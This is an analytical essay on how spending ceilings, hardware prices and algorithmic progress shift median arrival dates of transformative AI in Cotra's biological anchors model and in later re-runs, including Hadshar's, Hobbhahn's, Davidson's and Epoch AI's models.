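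Effective compute grows about elevenfold a year in this case until spending nears the ceiling. That is close to the conservative estimate of tenfold in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) and the 10.7-fold reported in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

The case also implies a probability of about 11% that TAI is affordable by the start of 2027. If we rule that out because TAI has not arrived, the 2030 probability drops to about 20% and the median moves to 2036.

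Cotra's spreadsheet starts counting algorithmic gains in 2025. Counting five earlier years of threefold annual gains would add 2.4 orders of magnitude and bring the median to 2031. It would also imply a 24% probability that TAI is already affordable. This makes lower estimates of algorithmic progress more plausible, though it doesn't refute the threefold rate.

The spending ceiling matters very little in the fully updated case and a great deal if Cotra's maxima on algorithmic gains stay in place.

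| Spending ceiling (share of GDP) | Median with Cotra's inputs | Updated inputs, Cotra's maxima kept | Updated inputs, no maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2057.5 | 2050.5 | 2036 |
| 0.3% | 2054.5 | 2047 | 2035 |
| 1% | 2052 | 2043.5 | 2034.5 |
| 3% | 2050.5 | 2040 | 2033.5 |
| 10% | 2050 | 2036.5 | 2033.5 |

With no maximum, algorithms and hardware together add 0.6 orders of magnitude a year even after spending levels off. A tenfold cut in the spending ceiling then delays arrival by about a year and a half. It lowers the 2030 probability by three percentage points and the 2040 probability by four or five.

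If the maxima are kept, algorithms stop improving after 2035. Spending has reached the ceiling by then, so affordable compute grows by only 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. Raising or lowering the ceiling tenfold therefore moves the median date by about seven years, and the full range in the table covers fourteen. Part of that range is unrealistic, because 10% of GDP would mean a single training run costing more than $3 trillion. Between 0.3% and 3%, the median still moves by seven years, compared with four on Cotra's original inputs.

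Updating the spending and hardware estimates therefore makes the arrival dates more sensitive to the spending ceiling, while lifting the ceiling on algorithmic progress makes them almost insensitive to it. A forecaster should decide whether algorithms can improve by more than a few orders of magnitude before asking whether 1% of GDP is the right spending limit.

### The inputs ranked

The table ranks changes to Cotra's 2020 inputs by how far they move the median arrival date. The compute column shows the difference in affordable effective compute in 2040, in orders of magnitude. For changes to algorithmic progress, this difference varies by anchor.

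| Change assumed | Compute in 2040 (OOM) | 2030 probability | 2040 probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, no maximum | +4.9 to +5.9 | +8.0 | about +33 | 14.5 years earlier |
| Hardware price halving time, 2.5 to 4.1 years | −0.7 | −0.8 | −5.2 | 11.5 years later |
| Spending doubling time, 2.5 to 8.4 years | −1.2 | −1.3 | −8.5 | 9.5 years later |
| Spending ceiling, 1% to 0.1% of GDP | −0.4 | −0.2 | −2.5 | 5.5 years later |
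| Hardware price halving time, 2.5 to 1.7 years | +0.8 | +0.9 | +6.3 | 5 years earlier |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025, 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | +1.0 | +3.8 | +7.9 | 4.5 years earlier |
| Spending ceiling, 1% to 10% of GDP | +0.1 | under 0.1 | +0.4 | 2 years earlier |
| No maximum algorithmic gain, Cotra's halving times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 years earlier |
| Largest run of $0.4 billion in 2025, growing 2.8-fold a year | +0.8 | +4.7 | +6.7 | 0.5 years earlier |
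| Algorithms improve threefold a year, maxima kept | +0.5 to +2.7 | +6.8 | +7.2 | 0.5 years earlier |

The 8.4-year doubling time for spending is the tournament's forecast, and recent growth has been far faster. The table includes it because Hadshar identifies it as the largest cause of the gap between the tournament's results and Cotra's, ahead of the hardware halving time. The rough copy gives the same order for the probability by 2050, which falls by 15 points with slow spending and 11 with slow hardware. Slow hardware has the larger effect on the median, because the ceiling would have limited the faster spending path anyway.

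A ranking for 2030 would look quite different. Faster algorithms would come first with or without the maximum, followed by the spending trend and the hardware correction, and both changes to the ceiling would come last.

The order also depends on how much each input changes. Varying the hardware halving time between 2.07 and 2.95 years moves the median by only three years either way, less than a tenfold cut in the ceiling does. If algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold, removing the maximum brings the median forward by six or seven years, about half as much as in the first row.

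The table omits the training requirements distribution, which could move the dates more than anything listed there. Lowering every anchor's requirement by one order of magnitude has the same effect as making hardware ten times cheaper, which makes the median date about four and a half years earlier. The anchors' median requirements span thirteen orders of magnitude.

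## What did others find when they re-ran the model with different inputs?

Published re-runs of the biological anchors model give median arrival dates from about 2036 to about 2090. Slow spending growth accounts for most of the delay in the latest dates. The earliest dates result from lower training requirements, different weights on the anchors and faster algorithmic progress, apparently with Cotra's spending path unchanged. The 1% ceiling has almost no effect on either result.

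### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The latest date comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 experts. They worked in teams and exchanged written arguments before settling on their final numbers.

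Superforecasters answered three questions about quantities similar to inputs in Cotra's model, though they weren't asked for the inputs themselves. The questions covered the cost of the computation in the largest AI experiment, the price of computing power, and the efficiency of training image classifiers. Each question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. Hadshar converted the median answers into inputs for Cotra's spreadsheet and kept Cotra's values for everything else, including the 1% ceiling.

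The aggressive case in the table combines the superforecasters' 5th percentile for hardware prices with their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms, and the conservative case does the reverse. The last two rows are hand calculations.

| | Median | Most aggressive | Most conservative | Cotra (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run at the start | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
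| Doubling time of spending | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years | 2.5 years |
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hardware price halving time | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Requirement halving time | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Probability by 2030 | 3% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| Probability by 2050 | 20% | 32% | 7% | 46% |
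| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 71% | 31% | 78% |
| Median arrival date | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 | 2052 |
| Largest run in 2100 | $17 billion | $160 billion | $1 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| Saturation date | about 2190 | about 2135 | after 2300 | 2047 |

Hadshar treats the two outer cases as roughly a 90% interval around the median. The true 90% interval is probably narrower, because each case sets every input to an extreme value at the same time.

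Spending never gets near the ceiling this century in any of the three cases. On the median path, the largest run in 2100 costs less than 0.01% of GDP, so even a ceiling of 0.01% would not limit spending until after 2100. The tournament therefore tests how much the starting level and growth of spending matter, but provides no evidence about whether 1% is a sensible limit.

The expert participants' inputs were about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's but produced similar results, except in their most aggressive case, which gave 51% by 2050, the only tournament result above Cotra's. Too few AI specialists answered these questions for a separate analysis.

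### How much of the delay comes from spending

The aggressive case supports Hadshar's view that slow growth in spending is the largest single cause of the gap. Its hardware starts at just over a quarter of the price of Cotra's and then improves at nearly the same rate, and its algorithms improve faster. Only its spending assumption is much more pessimistic than Cotra's, yet its probability for 2050 is 14 points lower.

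The rough copy of the training requirements distribution can separate the effects of the starting level of spending and its doubling time. With the tournament's median inputs, the copy gives 18 or 19% by 2050. Raising the starting level from $35 million to Cotra's $1 billion increases that to 30%, while shortening only the doubling time, to 2.5 years, increases it to 35%. Both changes together give 44%, compared with 51% for Cotra's full set of inputs. The copy's mid-century figures are about five points too high. Spending therefore accounts for about four fifths of the 2050 gap between the two sets of inputs, and the low starting level accounts for a substantial part of that.

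The same forecasts had a similar effect in Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model, which estimates training requirements from how language models improve with scale instead of from biology. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, found that the superforecasters' inputs moved the model's median arrival date from 2036 to 2065 and lowered the probability of arrival by 2050 from 70% to 38%. Growth in spending was again the biggest factor, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI assumed by default that spending would grow 34 to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' figure was 6 to 11%. Because both exercises use the same forecasts, the second adds no evidence that spending will grow slowly, but it does show that the effect of slow growth doesn't depend on Cotra's anchors.

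The superforecasters' own beliefs differed from both results. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability for TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined TAI as world output growing more than 15% in a year. Most of them evidently doubted that affordable computation would lead to such growth, or thought the computation requirements were much higher.

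### How the spending forecasts fared

The superforecasters' spending forecasts were far too low. Their median for the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and Epoch AI's central estimate for that year's GPT-4.5 run is eleven times as much. Even the low end of the range for GPT-4.5, about $130 million, is nearly double the most aggressive forecast. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was much closer, though too high by a factor of 2.5.

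Spending also passed the longer-range forecasts early. In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra noted that both groups in the tournament expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4.5 probably passed that range six years early. A doubling time of 8.4 years from $35 million implies about $300 million for 2050, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million in 2025.

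Converting these figures to a single doubling time also hides a slowdown in growth. Spending would have to double about every four years to rise from $35 million in 2024 to $100 million in 2030, then only every twelve or thirteen years to reach $300 million by 2050. A constant doubling time of 8.4 years gives about $53 million in 2030, half of what the forecasters expected. This has little effect on the results, since $100 million would not buy much more than $53 million on the model's scale.

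The forecasters' reasons help explain the miss. Some pointed out that the cost of the largest known runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others cited budget cuts at Meta and Google, a shortage of training text, or the limited value of runs longer than a few months. Forecasters who gave low estimates generally multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while those who gave high ones started from company budgets or national megaprojects, as Cotra had done.

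Extrapolating from a longer spending record would have helped more with 2030 than with 2024. Epoch AI found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Starting from $10 million in 2022, that rate gives only $58 million in 2024 but $11 billion in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the largest models of that year will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends continue. Most of that money would buy hardware that outlasts the run. But even if the run accounted for only an eighth of a $200 billion investment, it would cost more than a hundred times the tournament's forecast.

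The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined the 38 questions with known answers and found that forecasters often underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts in the field had given 24.6%. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

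Correcting the spending input alone makes the tournament's median 26 years earlier. In the rough copy, the median is 2087, close to Hadshar's figure of about 2090. If spending instead follows the recent trend up to a 1% ceiling, and the superforecasters' hardware and algorithm forecasts are left unchanged, the median becomes 2061.

### Hadshar's own choice of inputs

After comparing the two sets of forecasts, Hadshar chose her own values. She assumed the largest run in 2025 would cost $650 million, "somewhat arbitrarily" halfway between Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million and her best guess of $1 billion. For spending growth, she largely ignored the tournament because its forecasts for 2024 and 2030 already looked so wrong, and she lengthened Cotra's doubling time from 2.5 to three years.

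Hadshar had several reasons for expecting slower growth. Cotra's path assumes that a company can see a clear payoff from building a transformative model, and Hadshar thought this described an upper bound. She doubted the 1% ceiling for similar reasons.

She was more optimistic than Cotra had been in 2020 about algorithms and starting hardware prices. She assumed that a dollar would buy about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 and that compute requirements would halve every 1.3 to 2.3 years, depending on the anchor. Those halving times are about 35% shorter than Cotra's. Her halving time for hardware prices, 2.6 years, was slightly longer than Cotra's.

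Hadshar's result was a 53% probability by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%. The rough copy also gives 53% with a 1% ceiling, after correcting for its tendency to overestimate, which suggests that Hadshar left the ceiling at 1% despite her doubts. In the copy, her median is about 2048, and the probability is about 12% by 2030 and 38% by 2040. She warned against reading 53% as her own forecast, because she had not examined the training requirements distribution and was uncertain about this kind of modelling in general.

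Her spending inputs offset part of her optimism about hardware and algorithms. With Cotra's spending path, her median would have been about two years earlier. A ceiling of 0.3% of GDP, more in line with her doubts, would have delayed her median by only about one year, because her spending path is still well below 1% of GDP in 2048.

Her starting cost was 1.6 times Grok 4's in 2020 dollars, a better estimate than either Cotra's best guess or the tournament's. Her growth rate was less accurate, since doubling every three years means spending grows 1.26-fold a year, and recent estimates range from twofold to 3.5-fold. Replacing her spending with the trend moves the median to about 2043. Her hardware figure is probably too generous, at two to five times what Grok 4 and newer chips suggest, and correcting it would make that median one and a half to three and a half years later.

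### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She put the probability of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. These were personal estimates informed by the model, not the output of a new run.

Her most important reason was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting speed-up would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Automating AI research alone should take a smaller model than automating nearly all remote work.

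She had also assumed that such a model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does, and that training this ability would require long tasks and therefore a great deal of computation. She later decided that a system for AI research would not need this ability, since code is plentiful and much of the work gives quick feedback. This made the short-horizon anchor more plausible, and she added the possibility that TAI would need little more than a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

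The remaining reasons mattered less. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecast, and her hardware prices for 2020 had been nearly ten times too high.

In this revision, Cotra thought profitable AI products would attract more investment in research on chips and algorithms, so both might improve faster than past trends implied. But she became slightly more pessimistic about spending on a single training run, writing that a downturn in technology shares had made a $1 billion run by 2025 "a little less likely". By 2023, on Planned Obsolescence, she again expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025, but the known record supports her earlier doubt.

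Neither change could explain a ten-year shift. Lowering the starting cost to her conservative $300 million would delay the 2020 model's median by about one year. The hardware correction moves the median four and a half years earlier, and most of the rest of the shift must come from the lower bar and shorter tasks.

Spending did influence the shape of her new forecast. Her probabilities imply that the chance of TAI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but by only one point a year in the 2040s. When a reader questioned the drop, she replied that the spending boom could not last unless it led to TAI. At some point in the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing their budgets.

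That is a much tighter practical limit than 1% of GDP (about $380 billion in 2040), and it would take effect much sooner than she expected. On the trend path, the largest run costs about $10 billion in 2028 and close to $60 billion in 2030, so by her reasoning the yearly probability should start to fall in the early 2030s.

### Hobbhahn's version

*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* reaches a median of 2036 by changing the assumptions about compute requirements and algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn argues that brains learn under constraints that computers don't share, such as limited data and no way to learn in parallel, so a transformative model could be smaller than a brain. He also thinks that measures of algorithmic progress leave out better software for running AI chips and AI's contribution to its own development. He finds the genome and evolution anchors implausible.

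| Input or result | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's computation per second, relative to the brain | 10 times | one third | one tenth |
| Requirement halving time | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Hardware price halving time | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Weight on lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% |
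| Weight on medium- and long-horizon anchors | 45% | 52% | 30% |
| Weight on genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

He also gave a more cautious personal forecast with a median of 2041, to allow for wars, financial crises and other things outside the model. At the end of 2023 he wrote that he now found even the aggressive version too conservative and that his median was 2030 or earlier. He withdrew his one argument for later dates, slower hardware progress, because it left out the gains from lower-precision arithmetic.

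Assuming a smaller model has a large effect because the computation needed for training rises faster than model size. In Cotra's report, the data needed to train a network rises with its size to the power of 0.8, so the total computation rises with size to the power of 1.8. Making the model 1.5 orders of magnitude smaller therefore cuts the requirement under the three horizon anchors by about 2.7 orders of magnitude. In the rough copy, this brings the median forward by eight or nine years with Cotra's other inputs unchanged. Changing only the weights brings it forward by about three years. Assuming only faster algorithms brings it forward by a year at most, because Cotra's limits on algorithmic gains still apply. Once the other changes have moved the median into the 2030s, before those limits take full effect, faster algorithms bring it forward by about another two and a half years.

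Hobbhahn does not list spending among his disagreements, though he mentions "some smaller changes" besides the main ones. His results fit Cotra's spending path well. With that path and his other inputs, the rough copy gives 14% by 2025, 49% by 2036 and 77% by 2052, compared with his own figures of 10%, 50% and 75%. A much faster path would not fit, since trend spending would give 59% by 2036.

Adding the recent spending record to his version, with trend spending and a 1% ceiling, moves the median from 2036 to 2033. It also raises the probability by 2030 from 27% to 36%, about twice the gain that the same spending produces in Cotra's model.

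That version also gives about a 20% chance that TAI is affordable by the start of 2027. Ruling this out because TAI has not arrived makes the median later, between 2036 and 2037. The same correction moves the median in his original version to about 2040, so trend spending still makes the median about three years earlier.

### One spending path in four versions

The next table applies the trend to each version with a 1% ceiling and a 0.1% ceiling. The medians are estimates calculated with the rough copy, rounded to the nearest half-year. Hobbhahn's version matches his published median without adjustment, and the other three use the copy adjusted to match Cotra's median of 2052.

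| Version | Original spending | Trend, 1% ceiling | Trend, 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 2087 | 2061 | 2071.5 |
| Cotra (2020) | 2052 | 2051.5 | 2057.5 |
| Hadshar | 2048 | 2043 | 2050 |
| Hobbhahn | 2036.5 | 2033 | 2036 |

Faster spending barely moves Cotra's median because her spending path has already reached more than three quarters of the ceiling by 2052. In Hobbhahn's version, the same path has reached only 6% of the ceiling by the median date, and spending on the trend would be about 17 times as high. Faster spending would probably also bring Cotra's revised median forward. If lower requirements alone had moved the model's median to 2040, trend spending would bring it forward by about another three years.

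Spending growth can also matter when the median is late. The tournament has the latest median of the four and gains the most, 26 years, because its own spending is still below 1% of the ceiling in 2087.

When spending grows quickly, the ceiling itself affects the arrival date. Lowering it tenfold delays the tournament's median by more than ten years, because hardware prices fall slowly and algorithms reach their limits long before 2061. In Hobbhahn's version, the delay is only three years, because better algorithms still offset much of the lost spending in the mid-2030s.

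## Does the ceiling matter more in models where AI progress feeds back into spending and research?

The spending ceiling matters much more if better algorithms depend on more computing, and less if AI systems can speed up research. With fully updated inputs and no cap on algorithmic gains, a tenfold cut in the ceiling delays the median arrival date by about a year and a half. If algorithms improve only in step with computing, the same cut delays it by seven and a half years.

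The calculations so far change one input and hold the others fixed. This assumes that spending, hardware prices and algorithms are independent, which they probably aren't.

### How the inputs affect one another

Investors put more money into AI when it looks promising. If TAI needs relatively little computation, products should improve quickly and spending should exceed the trend. If it needs 10³⁸ FLOP or more, results may disappoint and budgets may stall. The earlier results use one spending path for both situations, so they probably understate the chance of the earliest and latest dates and overstate the chance of those in between.

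This link also makes the ceiling more likely to cause a long delay than a large speed-up. A developer close to TAI might raise more than 1% of GDP, but on Cotra's inputs a higher ceiling brings the median forward by only about two years. Disappointed investors might stop at $10 billion or $30 billion per training run, which would delay the median by eight to twelve years.

Heavy demand can also make chips more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a thousandfold increase in computing could cost more than a thousand times as much, partly because adjusting to it costs hardware producers money. The earlier results assume that ten times the money always buys ten times the computation, so they overstate the benefit of fast spending growth. If every tenfold rise in spending raised prices by 25%, ten times the money would buy eight times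 the computation, and the trend case would add about 4.2 points to the 2030 probability instead of 4.7. Over longer periods the effect may reverse, because chip sales pay for the research and factories that bring prices down.

The third link runs from spending to algorithms, because researchers need computing for the experiments that lead to better ones. In the earlier calculations, algorithms keep improving at the same rate under a lower ceiling, so those calculations understate the ceiling's effect. Gundlach and colleagues, who found that past gains depended on the size of the training run, argue that limits on computing would also make new gains harder to discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines the extreme case in which training compute stops growing. Capabilities would then eventually level off, even if automated researchers kept finding better algorithms.

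The rough copy of the training requirements distribution can show how much this link matters. On the recent trend, physical compute for the largest run grows by 0.57 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and threefold yearly algorithmic progress adds 0.48, so each OOM of compute comes with 0.84 OOM of algorithmic gain. The table compares three assumptions, all with the fully updated inputs. Under full dependence, that ratio always holds. Under partial dependence, each OOM of compute brings 0.31 OOM of algorithmic gain, and the rest of the algorithmic progress continues regardless of compute growth.

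| Spending ceiling (share of GDP) | Median, algorithms independent of compute | Median, partial dependence | Median, full dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2036 | 2038 | 2046 |
| 1% | 2034.5 | 2035 | 2038.5 |
| 10% | 2033.5 | 2033.5 | 2033.5 |

Under full dependence, algorithmic progress falls from 0.48 to 0.11 OOM a year once spending reaches the ceiling. A project with a tenth of the budget has to wait for cheaper hardware and GDP growth to make up the difference at 0.13 OOM a year, and faster algorithms no longer shorten the wait. A 10% ceiling gives the same date in all three columns because the median arrival date comes before that ceiling has much effect.

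The ratios come from research on how computing and staff contribute to algorithmic progress. One estimate for OpenAI is that each OOM of research input brings 0.95 OOM of algorithmic gain. Computing accounts for about a third of that effect and researchers for the rest. The full-dependence column is close to right if computing is the only real bottleneck, but the partial column is better if researchers matter as much as this estimate suggests. AI systems that do the researchers' work would weaken this dependence further, a possibility Tom Davidson's model includes.

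### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) starts from Cotra's model and adds feedback from AI progress to spending and research. Davidson, who like Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, forecasts a somewhat different event: the arrival of AI that could readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. His median estimate is that training such an AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Training AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take one ten-thousandth as much.

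In Davidson's model, AI starts to speed up research well before it can do every task. His conservative guess is that by the time AI can handle 20% of tasks in the economy, it will also handle 20% of AI research tasks and make that research about 1.3 times as fast. A more aggressive guess is that it will handle 40% of research tasks and make research 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automation cuts the time AI takes to go from 20% to all cognitive tasks by a factor of about two and a half.

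Spending also responds to AI progress, accelerating after a "wake-up" when important investors and governments realise that advanced AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. In the model, this happens once AI can perform about 6% of all economic tasks and 20% of AI research tasks. The extra money pays for larger training runs and for research on chips and algorithms.

Davidson caps the largest training run at 10% of the world's computing instead of at a share of GDP. With his original settings, the largest run reaches that cap in about 2029, and physical compute then grows by only about 25% a year. Cotra's model allows 36% a year even after spending reaches its ceiling in 2047. Davidson's limit therefore takes effect early and is fairly strict, yet his model gives full automation in about 2040.

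Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that adding self-improvement to Cotra's model moved the median from 2053 to 2043. This ten-year shift is larger than the one a tenfold change in the ceiling produces on Cotra's inputs. The 2043 date is probably a median over many runs, while the 2040 date comes from a run with Davidson's chosen settings.

Today's largest runs are far from using 10% of the world's AI computing. OpenAI's largest final run uses about 0.5% to 0.9%, based on multiplying OpenAI's share of that computing by the shares that go to research and to the run. If the compute in the largest run keeps growing about 4.2-fold a year and the world's supply grows 2.2- to 2.5-fold, the largest run would reach 10% between 2030 and 2032. The trend case reaches 1% of GDP in 2031, so the two limits would take effect at about the same time.

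From then on, bigger runs would depend mainly on how many chips the world makes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts a similar change for whole companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for now, but perhaps only for a few more years. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production to compensate would require dramatic economic changes.

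### The 2025 update to Davidson's model

Alexander credits John Crox with a 2025 update of Davidson's model that uses newer data from Epoch AI. The update makes two main changes and runs the model with each separately, which shows how much each one matters.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth figures only | late 2034 |
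| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The growth figures are 4x to 5x a year for physical compute and 3x a year for algorithms. Together, these gains bring full automation forward by a little over five years.

The estimate of current automation brings the date forward by eight years. Crox assumed that the leading models of late 2024, with an effective compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a plausible range of 1 to 10%. Davidson's model implies that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six more orders of magnitude, so Crox put the requirement for full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. In Cotra's terms, this changes the training requirements, not the growth of compute. It is also the less certain of the two changes, since Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence.

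Crox then raised the growth in chip spending after the wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, which brought takeoff forward by only about four months in the central scenario. This is probably because spending has so little time to compound. Over two years, the faster rate adds 0.14 OOM to the total, while effective compute grows by about one OOM a year. A spending limit that took effect during those two years would make little difference for the same reason.

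Spending still matters before the wake-up. Crox expected compute growth to slow because, at the current pace, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres by about 2030. In his scenarios with slower growth, full automation arrives in 2026 in the aggressive case, 2027 or 2028 in the central case and 2035 in the conservative case, with an average of 2030.

### Would better algorithm figures have fixed Cotra's forecast?

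Alexander argues that Cotra was close on spending and hardware but badly wrong on algorithms. He writes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations, which he puts at around 2030.

He is right about the level of spending so far. The largest known training run of 2025 cost about $400 million in 2020 dollars, which Cotra's model uses. Her $1 billion for that year was therefore 2.5 times too high, and her $1.3 billion for 2026 is within the range of current estimates. Her growth rate looks much too low, but that error has had only a year to build up. Replacing her spending path with the recent trend moves her median by only half a year, so it doesn't explain why her date was so late.

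The argument about algorithms is harder to accept. Threefold yearly progress barely moves Cotra's median from 2052 if her maxima stay in place. Removing the maxima as well brings it to 2037 or 2038, which is about two thirds of the way to 2030 but still seven or eight years late.

Alexander describes the 2030 date he cites as Davidson's model recalculated with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone give late 2034. The estimate that AI could already automate 2.5% of research tasks brings the date forward to 2030. Updating algorithms, hardware and spending together in Cotra's model similarly puts her median in 2034 or 2035. Both models therefore suggest that correcting the growth rates leads to the mid-2030s, and that a date around 2030 also needs a lower training requirement.

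Alexander's growth figures differ from those in the update.

| Yearly growth | Alexander | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute, observed | 3.6-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Algorithms, observed | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute, observed | 10.7-fold | about 12-fold |
| Effective compute, expected by the older models | 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold |

The observed figures are easy to reconcile. The update uses Epoch AI's headline rate for physical compute, but notes that the separate trends for spending and hardware don't quite match it. Spending growth of 2.6-fold and a 35% yearly improvement in hardware multiply to 3.5-fold, almost the same as Alexander's figure. The difference between 10.7 and 12 is only 0.05 OOM a year.

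The expected figures are further apart. (The two appearances of 3.6 in Alexander's column are a coincidence.) The update's 2.5-fold is the figure for Davidson's original settings and also fits Cotra's inputs after 2025, which give 2.1- to 2.5-fold depending on the anchor. Alexander's 3.6-fold is too high for those years, perhaps because it includes some of the rapid spending growth Cotra expected before 2025. With the lower baseline, the older models underestimated yearly growth in effective compute by a factor of nearly five instead of three. That strengthens Alexander's general point that the models predicted too little growth, but part of the extra error comes from physical compute, which weakens the case for blaming algorithms alone.

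### The Direct Approach model's spending limit

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has no feedback from AI progress to spending, but unlike Cotra's model, it treats the ceiling as uncertain. Its 80% interval for the maximum cost of a training run is 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. The median is about 0.14%, or $165 billion, which was around 0.6% of American GDP.

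Spending slows gradually on the way to the limit:

spending = limit × (1 − e^(−unlimited spending ÷ limit))

When spending would have just reached the limit if nothing held it back, actual spending is 63% of the limit, compared with half in the formula used here for Cotra's model. After that, spending grows only with world output.

The model's dates have shifted a lot with the growth rate of spending. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised yearly spending growth from 34 to 91% to 146 to 246%, and slightly increased its estimate of algorithmic progress. The median arrival date moved from 2036 to 2029, with a 57% probability of arrival by 2030. Epoch AI also made some smaller changes, but faster spending accounts for most of the added growth in effective compute. The technical appendix still contains the old growth rate.

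The new rate has fit spending well so far. Starting from $61 million in 2023, the middle of the range gives about $520 million for 2025, close to the estimated $490 million for Grok 4. The old rate would have given about $160 million.

At the new rate, spending would reach the median limit in 2030 or 2031, just after the median arrival date. It would reach the low end of the interval in 2028 and the high end in about 2033. The limit therefore has little effect on the median arrival date but probably a large effect on later dates, when the probability of arrival rises much more slowly, from 57% in 2030 to 85% in 2050.

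The limit hardly matters when spending grows slowly. Hadshar re-ran the model with forecasts from the expert participants in the 2022 tournament. Spending grew by 6 to 20% a year, and the median arrival date moved to 2052. At the middle of that growth range, spending would take most of a century to reach the median limit.

### What a slowdown in computing would do

In the more recent *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study how much AI progress would slow if growth in computing power slowed. They use the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

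In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and algorithmic progress depends only on the compute used for experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research computing, then

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of research computing

where both growth rates are in OOM a year. The 0.454 is the direct effect of more training compute, and the 0.95 adds the algorithms that come from more experiments. Halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon.

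They checked one part of this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. As the model predicts, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. They don't regard the test as decisive, and the rise levelled off a little for the largest models.

OpenAI's spending projections from 2025 imply that growth in its computing power will slow after about 2028. On that path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would if the trend continued. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

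Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference if their number keeps growing at its usual pace. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. The assumption that AI researchers can't make up for missing experiments matters more, since it rules out rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware. Recent data also fit strict proportionality less well. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that the time horizon has lately doubled about every four months. One explanation it offers is a temporary boost from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

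The spending ceiling would cause a sharper slowdown than the one in OpenAI's projections. In the trend case, the growth of physical compute falls from 0.57 to 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. If the growth of all research compute slowed as much, the time horizon would double every two and a half years instead of every seven months.

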